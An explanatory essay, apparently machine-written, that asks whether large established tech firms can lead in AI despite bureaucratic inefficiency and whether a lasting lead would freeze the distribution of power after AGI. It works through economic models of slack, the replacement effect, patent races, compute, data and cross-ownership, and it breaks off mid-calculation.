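# Can large incumbent firms lead in AI despite inefficient internal culture, and would their lead freeze society after AGI?

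## The question and the terms it uses

Some of the largest technology companies have more money, chips, data and users than their rivals in artificial intelligence (AI). They also have more layers of approval, more to lose from a bad product and more quarrels between departments. Whether they can lead in AI despite these obstacles matters to society as well as to business. If AI one day does most of the work that people now do for pay, the companies that control it, or their owners, might stay at the top permanently.

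Both questions came up in an exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In December 2024, L Rudolf L, a writer on AI, published *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* there. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. L Rudolf L argued that after AGI arrives, upstarts will no longer defeat those who already hold capital, and society may settle into a permanent order. The essay uses "capital" to mean factories, data centres and software as well as the money that pays for them. A commenter objected that large companies do not reliably beat upstarts today, giving Google as the main example, and asked why that would change. L Rudolf L replied that companies will be able to copy AI talent at will, and that AI should rid large organisations of some of their bureaucracy.

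At present, money produces results mostly through people, and large organisations often use people badly, which gives newcomers an opening. The essay's forecast holds only if AI removes that opening, so the objection about companies could also undermine its conclusion about society as a whole.

The forecast also depends on *labour-replacing AI*, which is a stronger condition than AGI. This is AI that does most paid work better or more cheaply than people, so that human labour loses most of its market value. A system that could do an accountant's job but cost more per hour to run than the accountant earns would be a step towards AGI, but it would replace nobody. Once the running cost falls far below the wage, employers no longer pay for the accountant's skill, even though the accountant is as skilled as before.

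*Social calcification* is a lasting loss of movement in who holds wealth and power, so that newcomers can no longer displace those at the top. L Rudolf L gives the example of a future in which a person matters because an uncle worked at OpenAI before AGI, much as a feudal family mattered because an ancestor had fought in the right battle. *The Intelligence Curse*, a later essay series that includes a revised version of the argument, describes a future in which today's power structures become "permanent and frozen". Calcification differs from inequality, since families can still rise and fall in a very unequal country. It also differs from poverty, because the best case L Rudolf L describes is a static society that resembles a much richer Norway. Calcification that becomes extremely hard to reverse, even over very long periods, is usually called *lock-in*.

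### Which firms count as incumbents

*Established firms* are the companies that were already large before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Apple. An *upstart* is a young company that competes with them but has less money, fewer users and less equipment. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were both upstarts in 2022. A *new leader* is an upstart that has become large and dominant. *Incumbent* is the loosest term, covering whoever holds a leading position at the time in question.

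By late 2026 both upstarts, Anthropic and OpenAI, had become large firms. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. On 19 November Anthropic held the largest initial public offering ever. Its market value at the end of that day was roughly $1.75 trillion, compared with $5.1 trillion for Apple and $3.8 trillion for Microsoft, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI remained private. According to reports from that month, it had just raised either $11 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*) or $15 billion (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). Both reports put its valuation at $1.25 trillion, up from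 $852 billion in March.

The new leaders still resemble upstarts in that they depend on other people's money. OpenAI sought as much as $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and, according to the higher of the two reports, raised $15 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports a forecast by Goldman Sachs analysts that the company will not generate positive full-year free cash flow until 2030. Google can pay for its AI out of an older business, which neither of the new leaders has.

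The answer can reverse depending on how "incumbent" is defined. Suppose that Anthropic has the best models in 2030. That would be a defeat for incumbents if the word means only the established firms, since Google would have lost despite its resources. It would be a victory if the word means whichever firm leads at the time, since Anthropic, worth more than a trillion dollars in 2026, would have held off its challengers for four years.

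"Incumbent" seems best defined separately for each half of the question. In the half about inefficient culture, it mainly means established firms that already had large bureaucracies and profitable products to protect when the present AI contest began. The new leaders may well acquire the same habits as they grow, and the argument will then apply to them too. In the half about society, it means whichever company leads when labour-replacing AI arrives, whether it was founded in 1975 or 2021.

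### Inefficiency and advantage

*Organisational inefficiency* is the gap between what a firm achieves and what it could achieve with the same people, money and equipment. The economist Harvey Leibenstein, who wrote the classic account of the idea, called it "X-inefficiency". Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, retold another economist's visit to two petroleum refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart. For many years labour productivity at one had been nearly double that at the other. Then new managers took over the weaker refinery, and it began to improve fast with the same workforce.

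Economists at the time mostly measured a different kind of waste, the loss that arises when monopolies or tariffs send resources to the wrong industries. The standard estimate multiplies the price distortion by the quantity distortion, halves the result, and scales it by the affected share of the economy. Leibenstein chose deliberately large numbers for his example, in which monopolists produce half of national output, charge 20 per cent too much and therefore sell 30 per cent less. The loss is then ½ × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.5, or 1.5 per cent of national income. Most published estimates were well below that. He contrasted these estimates with the results of advisers whom the International Labour Organization had sent into individual firms. The advisers often cut costs by more than 25 per cent without new capital, using better plant layouts, new work methods and payment by results.

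Leibenstein conceded that nobody had shown these firms to be typical. He also mentioned that some advisers who went back, in Pakistan for example, found firms using the old methods again. So a gap of this kind can close without new money, and it can reopen. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a later note on the article, he gave three causes of the gap: employment contracts that leave much unspecified, workers' discretion over their own effort, and firms that do not maximise profit.

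Economists were never comfortable with the idea, since it contradicts the assumption that firms keep their costs to a minimum. *Retrospectives* (2011), a history of the concept in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, describes a "firestorm of criticism" led by George Stigler. The idea is also hard to test, because nobody can observe what a firm could have achieved. When a large company holds back a chatbot, an outsider cannot easily tell whether its committees were paralysed or whether it had good reason to protect a profitable product. Evidence about culture at AI companies nearly always has this weakness. A clean comparison, like the one between the refineries, would need two organisations with similar equipment and work, and ideally a change of management at one of them.

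*Incumbency advantage* is any benefit a firm has because it is already large or leading, such as cash flow, data, distribution or access to politicians. The clearest example is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) observed that even the smartest approach would fail without billions of dollars of infrastructure. It put the cost of training one frontier model (one of the most capable general models of the day) at up to hundreds of millions of dollars, and soon perhaps $1 billion. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), Anthropic had nearly $900 billion in computing commitments. Its partners include Amazon and Google, so a company that overtakes the established firms in models may still rent its machines from them.

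### Three claims

Arguments about big companies and AGI often run together three claims that need separate evidence:

1. Large firms can lead in AI although they are inefficient.
2. AI will reduce the inefficiency of large firms more than it helps small ones.
3. A lasting lead by some firms would fix the wider distribution of power.

The LessWrong exchange touches on all of them. The commenter doubted that large organisations reliably win today, L Rudolf L replied that AI will favour them, and the essay's conclusion was about society.

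A crude formula helps distinguish them: a firm's results equal its resources multiplied by its efficiency, where efficiency is the fraction of its potential that it reaches. A small rival with 1 unit of resources and an efficiency of 0.9 would have a result of 0.9.

A large firm with 4 units and an efficiency of only 0.4 has a result of 1.6, so it leads comfortably despite the waste. If AI tools then make both firms 10 per cent more efficient, the large firm's relative lead stays the same, so AI has not favoured size. If the government also taxes the leader's profits heavily and spends the money on everyone else, and elections keep changing who governs, power in society could still change hands even if the lead lasted. In this example, only the claim that inefficient firms can lead is true.

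A company can be enormous and still give its AI researchers little more than a rival does. If the large firm has 1.4 units to the small firm's 1, and its efficiency is again 0.4, its result is 0.56. If AI then removes much of its bureaucracy, its efficiency might rise to 0.6, while the small firm, which had little bureaucracy to remove, goes from 0.9 to 0.95. The large firm's result rises by half and the small firm's by only about 6 per cent, but the large firm still trails by 0.84 to 0.95. If competition also forces whichever firm leads to sell AI cheaply to everyone, newcomers in every other industry can use it to rise, so the leader's position would not fix who leads in other markets.

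The claim about society can hold even if both claims about large firms are false. A lean upstart could take the lead, AI tools could suit small teams best, and the established firms could never catch up. If the upstart's systems then replaced most paid labour and it kept the best of them for itself, its shareholders and a few allied officials could end up holding nearly everything of value. Outsiders could no longer earn enough to challenge them, so their power would be entrenched, even though bureaucracy in large companies had played no part.

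The formula leaves out a lot. For example, a badly run company may put its whole budget into the wrong project, in which case more money buys no progress. But the formula does show that measuring resources and efficiency, however well, cannot settle the claim about society, which depends on ownership, taxation, prices and law.

### Firms, owners and rulers

It also matters whose position would last. A firm can keep its lead, its owners can keep their wealth, or a ruling group can keep control of the state, and any of these can happen without the others.

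A firm can lose its position in AI while its shareholders keep a stake in the winner, as Anthropic's ownership shows. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six co-founders together own about 10 per cent of the company, a stake that The Korea Times values at nearly $150 billion at the offering price. Amazon owns nearly 15 per cent and Google around 13 per cent, according to Mint, so these two established firms together hold almost three times as much as the founders. If Claude drove Google's own models out of the market, Google would lose its position in AI, but its shareholders would still have a claim on Anthropic worth roughly $200 billion at current prices.

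Owners who spread their money widely have even less reason to care which firm wins. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander restates L Rudolf L's argument in these terms. After AGI everyone has roughly equally good AI advisers, so everyone earns the same return, and all existing fortunes grow at the same rate. If one family starts with 1,000 times the wealth of another and both fortunes grow at rate *r* for *t* years, the ratio between them is 1,000(1 + *r*)^*t* / (1 + *r*)^*t*, which is still 1,000. The leading firm could change every year and the ranking of families would not move. (The sum assumes that neither family spends more of its returns than the other, which is a large assumption over a century.)

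The AI researcher Paul Christiano had started from a similar picture in *Machine intelligence and capital*. In his simple model, whoever controls resources today controls whatever those resources produce tomorrow. He calls the model naive and says it does not fit the evidence, but he sees a good chance that AI will change how accumulation works, so that the distribution of resources shortly after human-level AI has very long-lasting consequences. His concern is who holds resources, which could stay fixed even if the leading companies changed repeatedly.

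The members of a ruling group make binding rules and can enforce them, but they need not own shares. A company valued at a trillion dollars still has no army or legislature, and Moran notes that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over the military use of its models. Rulers can also change while owners stay the same. Seats in Congress changed hands in November 2026, when the Democrats won a sweeping midterm victory, arguably helped by public hostility to data centres. Anthropic's founders became far richer on paper that same month.

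In the opposite case, a government could seize the leading AI developer. The company might keep its technical lead under new management while its shareholders lost their fortunes, and the officials who ordered the seizure would gain power.

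## The case that internal inefficiency costs large firms the lead

A LessWrong commenter doubted that large companies reliably beat upstarts, even with ten times the brains and a hundred times the capital. The main example was Google, which the commenter judged to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic despite having almost every advantage on paper that the commenter could think of. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the company owns the AI laboratory DeepMind. It runs its own data centres, designs its own AI chips and holds data that rivals would struggle to collect, such as the text of the books it scanned. It also has cash from its search engine and reaches users through Gmail, Docs, Sheets and millions of phones.

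The commenter argued that talented people help a company only to the extent that they share its goals. Startup employees own shares and know that failure would end the company, so a startup can often get 10 or 100 times more out of fewer people. At a large company, an able researcher can have a successful career while the company falls behind. The commenter cited Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind. In the commenter's view, Hassabis had made a major strategic error if he was trying to lead the race to AGI, yet he kept his job, which suggested that Google's short-term objectives rewarded something else.

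If the multiplier really were ten, a company with ten times the staff would only match the startup, but the commenter gave no measurement of it. The inference from Hassabis is also weak, since a company may keep an executive after a mistake because nobody better is available. Another participant replied that Google's Gemini models were by then competitive with Claude and GPT-4, and that OpenAI, worth about $150 billion and backed by Microsoft, was not a poor outsider. The commenter had admitted that the example "might still be falsified". One company cannot show what large companies reliably do, so the objection needs a general reason why large companies tend to be wasteful, and evidence from other industries.

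### When money fails to buy talent

L Rudolf L agreed that it is hard to buy talent with money today, and gave similar examples. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, when he had $4.7 billion. SpaceX started two years later. When L Rudolf L wrote, Blue Origin had 11,000 employees to SpaceX's 13,000, yet SpaceX was far ahead, and L Rudolf L found it hard to see what Bezos could have done to avoid losing. A century earlier, the Wright brothers had built a working aeroplane with money from their bicycle shop, while Samuel Langley's well-funded project failed.

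The essay gives two main reasons. First, people with money usually cannot judge talent. They notice researchers whose papers have already drawn attention, so they all chase the same few stars and miss people who have not yet had visible success. Second, many of the best people do not want to be bought. A top mathematician may care mostly about elegance, and a founder with a strong conviction would probably make a poor employee. When a giant company pays a fortune for a tiny startup, it is betting that a few people there can do what its thousands of employees could not.

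A reader of the essay disputed the SpaceX example, writing that SpaceX has never had less money than Blue Origin. According to this reader, Blue Origin's money came with fewer obligations because all of it came from Bezos, while SpaceX relied on investment, development contracts and sales. The reader gave no figures. If the reader is right, the example doesn't show a poor company beating a rich one, but it may still support the commenter's point about incentives. SpaceX's customers and investors could stop paying if its rockets kept failing, while Bezos could fund slow progress at Blue Origin for as long as he liked.

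Blue Origin was also never an incumbent. The established rocket makers in the United States were Boeing and Lockheed Martin. SpaceX overtook them as well, so they are arguably better examples for the commenter's argument. Langley was not an incumbent either, since nobody had an aeroplane business to protect in 1903. L Rudolf L also picked all these cases because the underdog won, which leaves out the forgotten underdogs who failed, such as bicycle mechanics whose aeroplanes never flew.

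### Slack where pressure is weak

Leibenstein offered a more general reason why rich organisations waste resources. People dislike exerting effort, searching for better methods and supervising others. Where competition is light, they do less of these things and enjoy a quieter life and better relations with their colleagues. Where competition is fierce, they do more of them because the firm may otherwise go under. He cited earlier work on firms that let their unit costs rise when profits were high. He also quoted a company president whose company's spending had differed from its forecast by 30 per cent, mostly because of inefficiency and poor quality in manufacturing. The company tried new production methods and hired engineering consultants only after this shock, although it could have done both without it.

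Managers often knew of better methods but did not use them. Advisers from the International Labour Organization noted that managers who had seen a new method work in one part of a plant did not try it in the rest. In American copper mines, electric locomotives cut costs by 67 per cent, yet about fifteen years after their introduction they made up less than a third of the locomotives in use. A British study of 600 consulting jobs found that productivity rose by 53 per cent on average and that firms earned a return of about 200 per cent on the consultants' fees. Firms that hire consultants may have more to fix than most, so the average firm would probably gain less. Leibenstein was surprised that so few firms bought such advice.

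He also showed how a whole industry can stay inefficient. In his model, each firm adjusts its cost in response to the industry's average cost in the previous period. If every firm's cost this year is 40 plus half of last year's average, an average that starts at 100 falls to 90, then 85, then 82.5, and eventually settles at 80, because 40 plus half of 80 is 80. The firms might be able to produce at 50, but no rival has costs low enough to make them try. If newcomers with a cost of 50 then take a fifth of the market, the average drops and the older firms respond until their costs settle at 75, which is still far above 50.

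The model suggests that several large AI companies could all be slow to release products without noticing, as long as they compared themselves with one another, and that they would speed up once a faster upstart appeared. This kind of slack could explain why a large company loses to an upstart at first, but it doesn't explain as well why the company would keep losing, unless something stops it from responding.

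Leibenstein's evidence also comes from work far removed from AI, namely weaving, locomotive repair and orange picking, and he said that he had left the introduction of new commodities out of his account. Managers who tolerate an inefficient factory may still recognise an important invention. An efficient company may also miss one, and the next theory describes a company that works hard on the wrong arrangement.

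### Old knowledge and old customers

In 1990 the management scholars Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark used the term *architectural innovation* for a change in how a product's parts fit together that leaves the parts mostly unchanged. A large firm tends to organise its departments around its existing product, with a team for each part and settled habits about what one team needs to tell another. These habits save time while the product stays the same, but they become misleading when the arrangement of the parts changes. The firm may not notice, because it still understands each part well.

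Xerox invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier. In the mid-1970s competitors brought out much smaller and more reliable machines that needed little new science or engineering. Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive machine and lost half of its market share in that time. RCA had a similar experience with radios. In the mid-1950s its research centre built a prototype portable transistor radio, but the company saw little reason to pursue what looked like an inferior product. Sony used the small radio to enter the American market. RCA could not match Sony's sets, even though Sony built them for years with technology licensed from RCA.

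Google may be a similar case, because it invented the transformer but other companies used it to build the first popular chatbot. The comparison needs evidence that the way Google had divided up its work caused its delay. Google could instead have been slow because it was wary of harming a profitable product.

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen blamed the influence of a firm's best customers for the loss of its lead. A *disruptive* product starts out worse by those customers' standards, but it is simpler and cheaper, and it sells in a small market that the leading firms ignore. It then improves until it is good enough for the main market too. At each stage, the leading firm has sensible reasons to stay out. Its customers ask for improvements to existing products, the new product promises lower margins, and the small market would add little to its revenue.

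*How startups beat incumbents* (2024), an essay by a founder of the web-hosting company WP Engine, gives rough numbers for the last of these. Its rule of thumb is that a new product line should add at least 10 per cent to a company's revenue. A development team can cost $2 million a year or more, and a mature software company spends about a fifth of its revenue on development, so each team's product has to bring in at least $10 million. A startup of three people can do well with a product that brings in $1 million. These are one founder's estimates, and the largest companies plainly do not follow the rule exactly. Google's parent had revenue of about $280 billion in 2022, so the rule would have excluded any new product expected to bring in less than $28 billion. A weaker version of the rule is plausible, though, especially for a product whose future market nobody can estimate.

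Christensen's remedy was to put the new product in an independent unit with its own small customers. DeepMind had a lot of independence within Google, but according to the commenter, that was not enough.

### Why a well-run firm may also wait

None of Christensen's managers is lazy or confused, and economists have an even simpler account in which a perfectly efficient monopolist holds back from innovating. Suppose that a company earns 8 from its existing product and could earn 10 from a new one that would replace it. The company would gain only 2 by switching, because it would lose the original 8. An outsider has no existing profit to lose. Economists call this difference the *replacement effect*, and Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, traces it to Kenneth Arrow's 1962 work.

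Arrow proved the result for inventions that lower the cost of making a product. Suppose buyers take 20 − *p* units at a price of *p*, and an invention cuts the cost of each unit from 10 to 8. In a competitive industry the price is 10 and buyers take 10 units, so an inventor can charge producers a royalty of 2 on each unit and collect 20. A monopolist facing the same buyers charges 15 before the invention and sells 5 units, for a profit of 25. Afterwards it charges 14 and sells 6, for a profit of 36. It gains 11, little more than half of what the inventor collects. The monopolist gains less because it already has a profit to replace and because it sells fewer units on which to save.

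Arrow assumed that no one else could invent or enter the market. He noted that a firm whose monopoly is temporary and open to challenge by other inventors is closer to the competitive case. The large technology companies mostly fit that description, so his result can't be applied to them without considering what happens when a new competitor enters.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked this in 1982. In their model, an incumbent and an entrant bid for a patent on the new product, and whoever spends more on research wins it for certain. If the incumbent is the same company with its 8, it earns 10 by winning. If the entrant wins, the two compete, and the incumbent earns 3 and the entrant 4. The incumbent's stake is now 10 − 3 = 7 and the entrant's is only 4, so the incumbent will outbid it.

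| Situation | Incumbent earns with the new product | Incumbent earns without it | Incumbent's stake | Entrant's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one else can enter | 10 | 8 | 2 | – |
| An entrant would compete with the old product | 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| The entrant's product would make the old one worthless | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The threat of entry turns the incumbent's reason to delay into a reason to hurry. The incumbent wins whenever one seller would earn more than two competitors combined, as here, where 10 is more than 3 + 4. But if it has to spend a little over 4 to beat the entrant, it keeps a little under 6, which is less than the 8 it had before the threat.

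Gilbert lists the conditions this result needs, and several of them look doubtful for AI. The patent must exclude everyone else, and there must be no other way into the market. No developer has ever held an exclusive right to build chatbots. Suppose the incumbent launches its product and the entrant enters anyway, leaving the incumbent with 5. Launching then improves the incumbent's position only from 3 to 5, so its stake is back to 2.

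The result also depends on whether patents can be sold. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that Gilbert and Newbery had implicitly assumed that they can't. If they can, an entrant who is better at research always wins the race. In the example, the entrant can then sell the patent to the incumbent for a price between 4 and 7, and both do better than if they compete. An incumbent that is bad at research could keep its market this way if the entrant is willing to sell.

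Research is also a gamble, and a larger budget does not guarantee success. Jennifer Reinganum made this the basis of her reply, *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, in which the incumbent wins the patent less often than the entrant does. A rough version of her argument follows from the table. Let *p* be the chance that the entrant will succeed if the incumbent does not. The incumbent's expected stake is then a mixture of 2 and 7:

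2(1 − *p*) + 7*p* = 2 + 5*p*

This is more than the entrant's 4 only when *p* is above 0.4. If the new product would make the old one worthless, the incumbent's stake is 2 + 8*p*, which is less than the entrant's 10 unless the entrant is certain to succeed.

An incumbent's incentive to spend therefore depends heavily on how likely it thinks a rival is to succeed. A company that gives an upstart a 10 per cent chance has a stake of 2.5 and will be in no hurry. Once the upstart looks almost certain to succeed, the stake rises to nearly 7 and the company has good reason to spend heavily. An observer who saw only its behaviour might conclude that its culture had changed, even though it has the same people and committees.

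In later models, past research helps future research, but who benefits varies by model. In some, a firm that falls far enough behind gives up, and the leader can carry on as if it were alone. In a model by Ulrich Doraszelski that Gilbert describes, the leader may instead rest on the knowledge it has already built up while the follower spends more and catches up. Gilbert concludes that economists have many models of competition and innovation, and that the right one depends on the market. We therefore cannot tell from theory alone whether large AI companies will be slow. But slowness is poor evidence of a bad culture, because the replacement effect can also cause it, and in that case better management would not fix it.

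### The record outside AI

The hard disk industry is an unusually good test, and it was Christensen's leading example. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) studied its manufacturers from 1981 to 1998, when the industry moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. An earlier draft explains that he assembled the data from industry publications. To find out why established makers adopted the new drives later than entrants did, he built a model in which each firm weighs the sales a new drive would take from its old ones, the benefit of moving before its rivals, and its own costs of innovating.

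According to Igami's 2013 draft, the established makers had strong reasons to move first and a substantial cost advantage over the entrants, but they were reluctant to do so. Fear of losing sales of their old products explains at least 51 per cent of the delay, which is good evidence for the replacement effect in an industry with real competition. This gives the commenter only limited support, because at most 49 per cent of the delay is left for all other causes, and bad incentives inside the firm would be only one of these. The established makers' cost advantage is also hard to reconcile with the picture of an organisation that cannot get anything done.

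The results across industries are less clear. Gilbert surveys the empirical literature and finds moderate support for the view that large firms profit more from new processes, because they can apply each saving to more units. For new products, he finds little evidence that monopoly or high concentration promotes innovation, and some evidence that competition does. This favours the commenter only mildly, because a competitive industry can still consist of large firms. Few of the studies account for the conditions that matter in theory, such as how well patents protect an invention. A weaker incentive to innovate also doesn't mean that large firms usually fail.

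## The case that resources outweigh inefficiency

A company that wastes half its resources can still beat an efficient rival if it has enough of them. This is more plausible in frontier AI than in most software, because a competitive model needs far more money and equipment than a competitive app. Established firms have five advantages that might make up for slow committees: the scale to spread training costs, profits from older businesses, their own chips and data centres, user data, and products people already have.

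### Training costs and the profits that cover them

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of an AI model into three parts. The developer first trains a general model, at a cost that doesn't depend on how many people will use it. It may then spend much less adapting the model to one purpose, such as analysing medical records. After that, it pays a little each time the model answers a question. One estimate put the computing cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 at $130 million, which is $130 per customer if there are 1 million customers and 26 cents if there are 500 million. The same model can write code, plan holidays and edit text, so a company with many products can spread the training cost further.

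Spending on computing for frontier models had grown about threefold a year over the previous fifteen years. If that continued, spending would rise from $130 million in 2023 to about $3.8 billion in 2026. Such estimates usually count only the final training run, not the trial runs before it, so the real cost is higher.

But high costs have not kept newcomers out. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard where users pick the better of two models' answers. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had a model in the top three. Korinek and Vipra conclude that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market. This evidence suggests that a competitor needs a great deal of money but doesn't have to be an established firm.

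Earning the money back is harder. In November 2024 the top model on the leaderboard had only a 57.7 per cent chance of beating the fourth-placed one, so customers lost little by switching. When products are this similar, sellers tend to undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of running the model. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to it. If a model costs $4 billion to train and brings in only $1 billion more than it costs to run, its developer has to find another $3 billion before it can train the next one. Google can take that from search advertising, while a startup has to raise it from investors again.

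Meta gave its Llama models away, which it could afford to do because it earns its money from advertising on its social networks. The first Llama model, released in February 2023, was clearly worse than the best models of the time, but an independent company with a model of similar quality then had to compete with a free one.

Profits from another business let a company survive a price war, but they do not make its models better. They also matter less when investors readily fund newer competitors. By late 2026 investors valued both OpenAI and Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars, so lack of money had not stopped either of them. The established firms' advantage would be much larger if investors stopped funding the new leaders before they became profitable.

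### Chips, data centres and electricity

A company that makes its own chips avoids paying another company's profit margin. The saving can be larger than it looks, because two sellers who each add a margin raise the final price by more than one seller would. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) traces this result to a 1950 paper by Spengler.

For example, suppose each unit of an AI service needs one chip, a chip costs 4 to make, and customers buy 20 − *p* units at a price of *p*. A company with its own chips earns the most by charging 12. It sells 8 units and earns 64. If a monopolist sells the chips instead, it charges the developer 12 per chip. The developer then charges its customers 16, sells 4 units and earns 16, while the chip maker earns 32. The company with its own chips sells twice as much at a lower price and earns more than the developer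 and chip maker combined.

The example exaggerates the practical benefit, since designing a chip is expensive and the result may be worse than the one already on sale. But the monopoly is realistic. According to Akimitsu, one firm supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. Korinek and Vipra identify the dominant supplier as Nvidia, which supplied all the leading developers at the end of 2023.

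Some infrastructure is also hard to buy quickly at any price. A new power plant in the United States now typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid, up from under two years in 2008. New transmission lines can take four to eight years. A richer newcomer would have to wait for the large data centres and power supply that an established company already has.

Computing power also attracts people. Korinek and Vipra point out that AI researchers generally prefer employers with enough computing power for cutting-edge work. L Rudolf L argued that money is a poor way to buy talent, but a researcher who would turn down a higher salary might still move for the chance to run larger experiments. This helps established firms only if their researchers can use the machines, and internal quarrels over access could cancel the benefit.

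Owners of data centres could also withhold them from competitors. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned in a 2024 update on AI models, which Korinek and Vipra summarise, that firms that control critical inputs might restrict access to them. The US Federal Trade Commission had raised a similar concern in June 2023 about uneven control of data, talent and computing power. But a cloud company that turned away a large AI developer would lose one of its best customers, and a developer with several suppliers, such as Anthropic, which rents from both Amazon and Google, could take its business elsewhere. The threat is therefore most serious when all suppliers are short of capacity.

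### Data and distribution

Developers have already used much of the high-quality text on the public internet, which makes private data more valuable. Large technology companies hold searches, emails, photos, videos and records of what people do on their platforms. Public data has also become harder to collect. One study that Korinek and Vipra cite found that 79 per cent of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software.

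However, a new leader can buy some of the data it lacks. A public document from September 2026, collected in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), estimates OpenAI's agreement for access to Reddit's content at around $70 million. That is a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. Developers can also generate training data with AI, using computing power to make up for scarce text. This shifts the advantage from companies with large archives towards those with large data centres.

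Private data may matter more when a model is in use than when it is being trained. The economist Joshua Gans distinguishes the data that trains a model from the data it uses to carry out a user's task. An assistant that can read a person's calendar and email can arrange a meeting better than an equally capable assistant that can't. Google and Microsoft already hold many people's calendars and email, whereas a newcomer has to ask for access.

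Large incumbents also already have users. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT had 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft's products had 30 per cent, and Google had 7 per cent. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, so Microsoft had gained more than four times Google's share with technology it had not built, which is good evidence that distribution is valuable. But Google also reached a vast number of people through its existing products and still did badly, so distribution seems to multiply the value of a good model rather than replace it.

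These figures are for a market worth only about $3 billion, in which many companies had barely begun to sell anything. A slow company with good distribution may also recover later, because its users are still there when it finally has a competitive product. The second risk the CMA identified was that firms with strong positions in consumer or business markets could use those positions to distort competition between AI models. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* reports Korinek and Vipra's related worry that AI developers will have growing reasons to merge with the makers of products that use their models.

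### Owning part of the competition

Microsoft, Amazon and Google can profit from AI even when their own models trail, because they own parts of the companies that are ahead. By late 2024 Microsoft had put almost $14 billion into OpenAI. Amazon's stake of nearly 15 per cent in Anthropic was worth about $260 billion at the end of the first day of trading, and Google's was only slightly smaller.

An established firm can gain from such a partnership in three ways:

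- **Its shares rise in value.** If Anthropic's market value increases by $100 billion, Amazon's stake gains almost $15 billion.
- **It sells computing power.** In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying an additional $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to a report in the collection that Cen and colleagues assembled.
- **It can use the technology.** Another report in the collection, from April 2026, states that Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, although the partnership is no longer exclusive.

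These gains are large, but smaller than the gains from winning. A company that owns 15 per cent of the leader receives 15 per cent of any increase in the leader's value, plus a profit on the computing power it sells. If its own AI business had grown by the same amount, it would have kept the whole increase.

A small stake in a rival also does little to reduce an incumbent's incentive to compete. In the previous section's patent race, the incumbent had 7 at stake and the entrant 4. If the incumbent owns 15 per cent of the entrant, it receives 0.6 when it loses. Its gain from winning therefore falls from 7 to 6.4, still more than the entrant's 4. If it owned half the entrant, the gain would fall to 5. Cloud sales to the entrant would lower it further, so a company that both supplies a rival and owns part of it might eventually be content to come second.

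Large companies can also hire a startup's team without buying the startup. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind made one with Character.ai. These deals are evidence that talented teams can be bought, although all three startups were much weaker than OpenAI or Anthropic. In October 2024 OpenAI was strong enough to insist that its new investors, including Nvidia, not invest in its rivals.

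It is less clear how much control a stake brings. The CMA's third risk was that partnerships between key players could extend their dominance. In January 2024 the FTC opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Cen and colleagues found at least one report of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI for every month from November 2022 to October 2026. Google and Anthropic appeared together in 44 of those 48 months. The ties have clearly lasted, but the number of reports cannot show who makes the decisions.

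Some of the money also circulates among the same companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 is a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, which invested in OpenAI, which buys computing power from Microsoft. Nobody has shown that the dollars Microsoft invested came back to it this way, but its investment in OpenAI and its sales to OpenAI both depend on demand for OpenAI's products. If that demand disappointed, Microsoft would lose on both. Its stake protects it if OpenAI outcompetes it, but not if the whole AI market shrinks.

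### Waste and delay

"Inefficiency" can mean that a company wastes its resources or that it acts late. The two have very different effects in a fast-moving field, as an example with invented numbers shows. A firm's *useful compute* is its computing power multiplied by the share it doesn't waste. As in the first section, the large firm has 4 units of computing power and an efficiency of 0.4, so its useful compute is 1.6. Its rival has 1 unit and this time wastes nothing, so its useful compute is 1.

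Now suppose that useful compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year. This combines two rough estimates: developers use about 5 times as much computing power each year, and better algorithms let them get about 3 times as much out of it. If *g* is the yearly growth factor, the rival needs this many months to grow from 1 to 1.6:

12 × ln(1.6) / ln(*g*)

With *g* = 15, the answer is about 2.1. The large firm has four times the equipment, and it leads by only two months.

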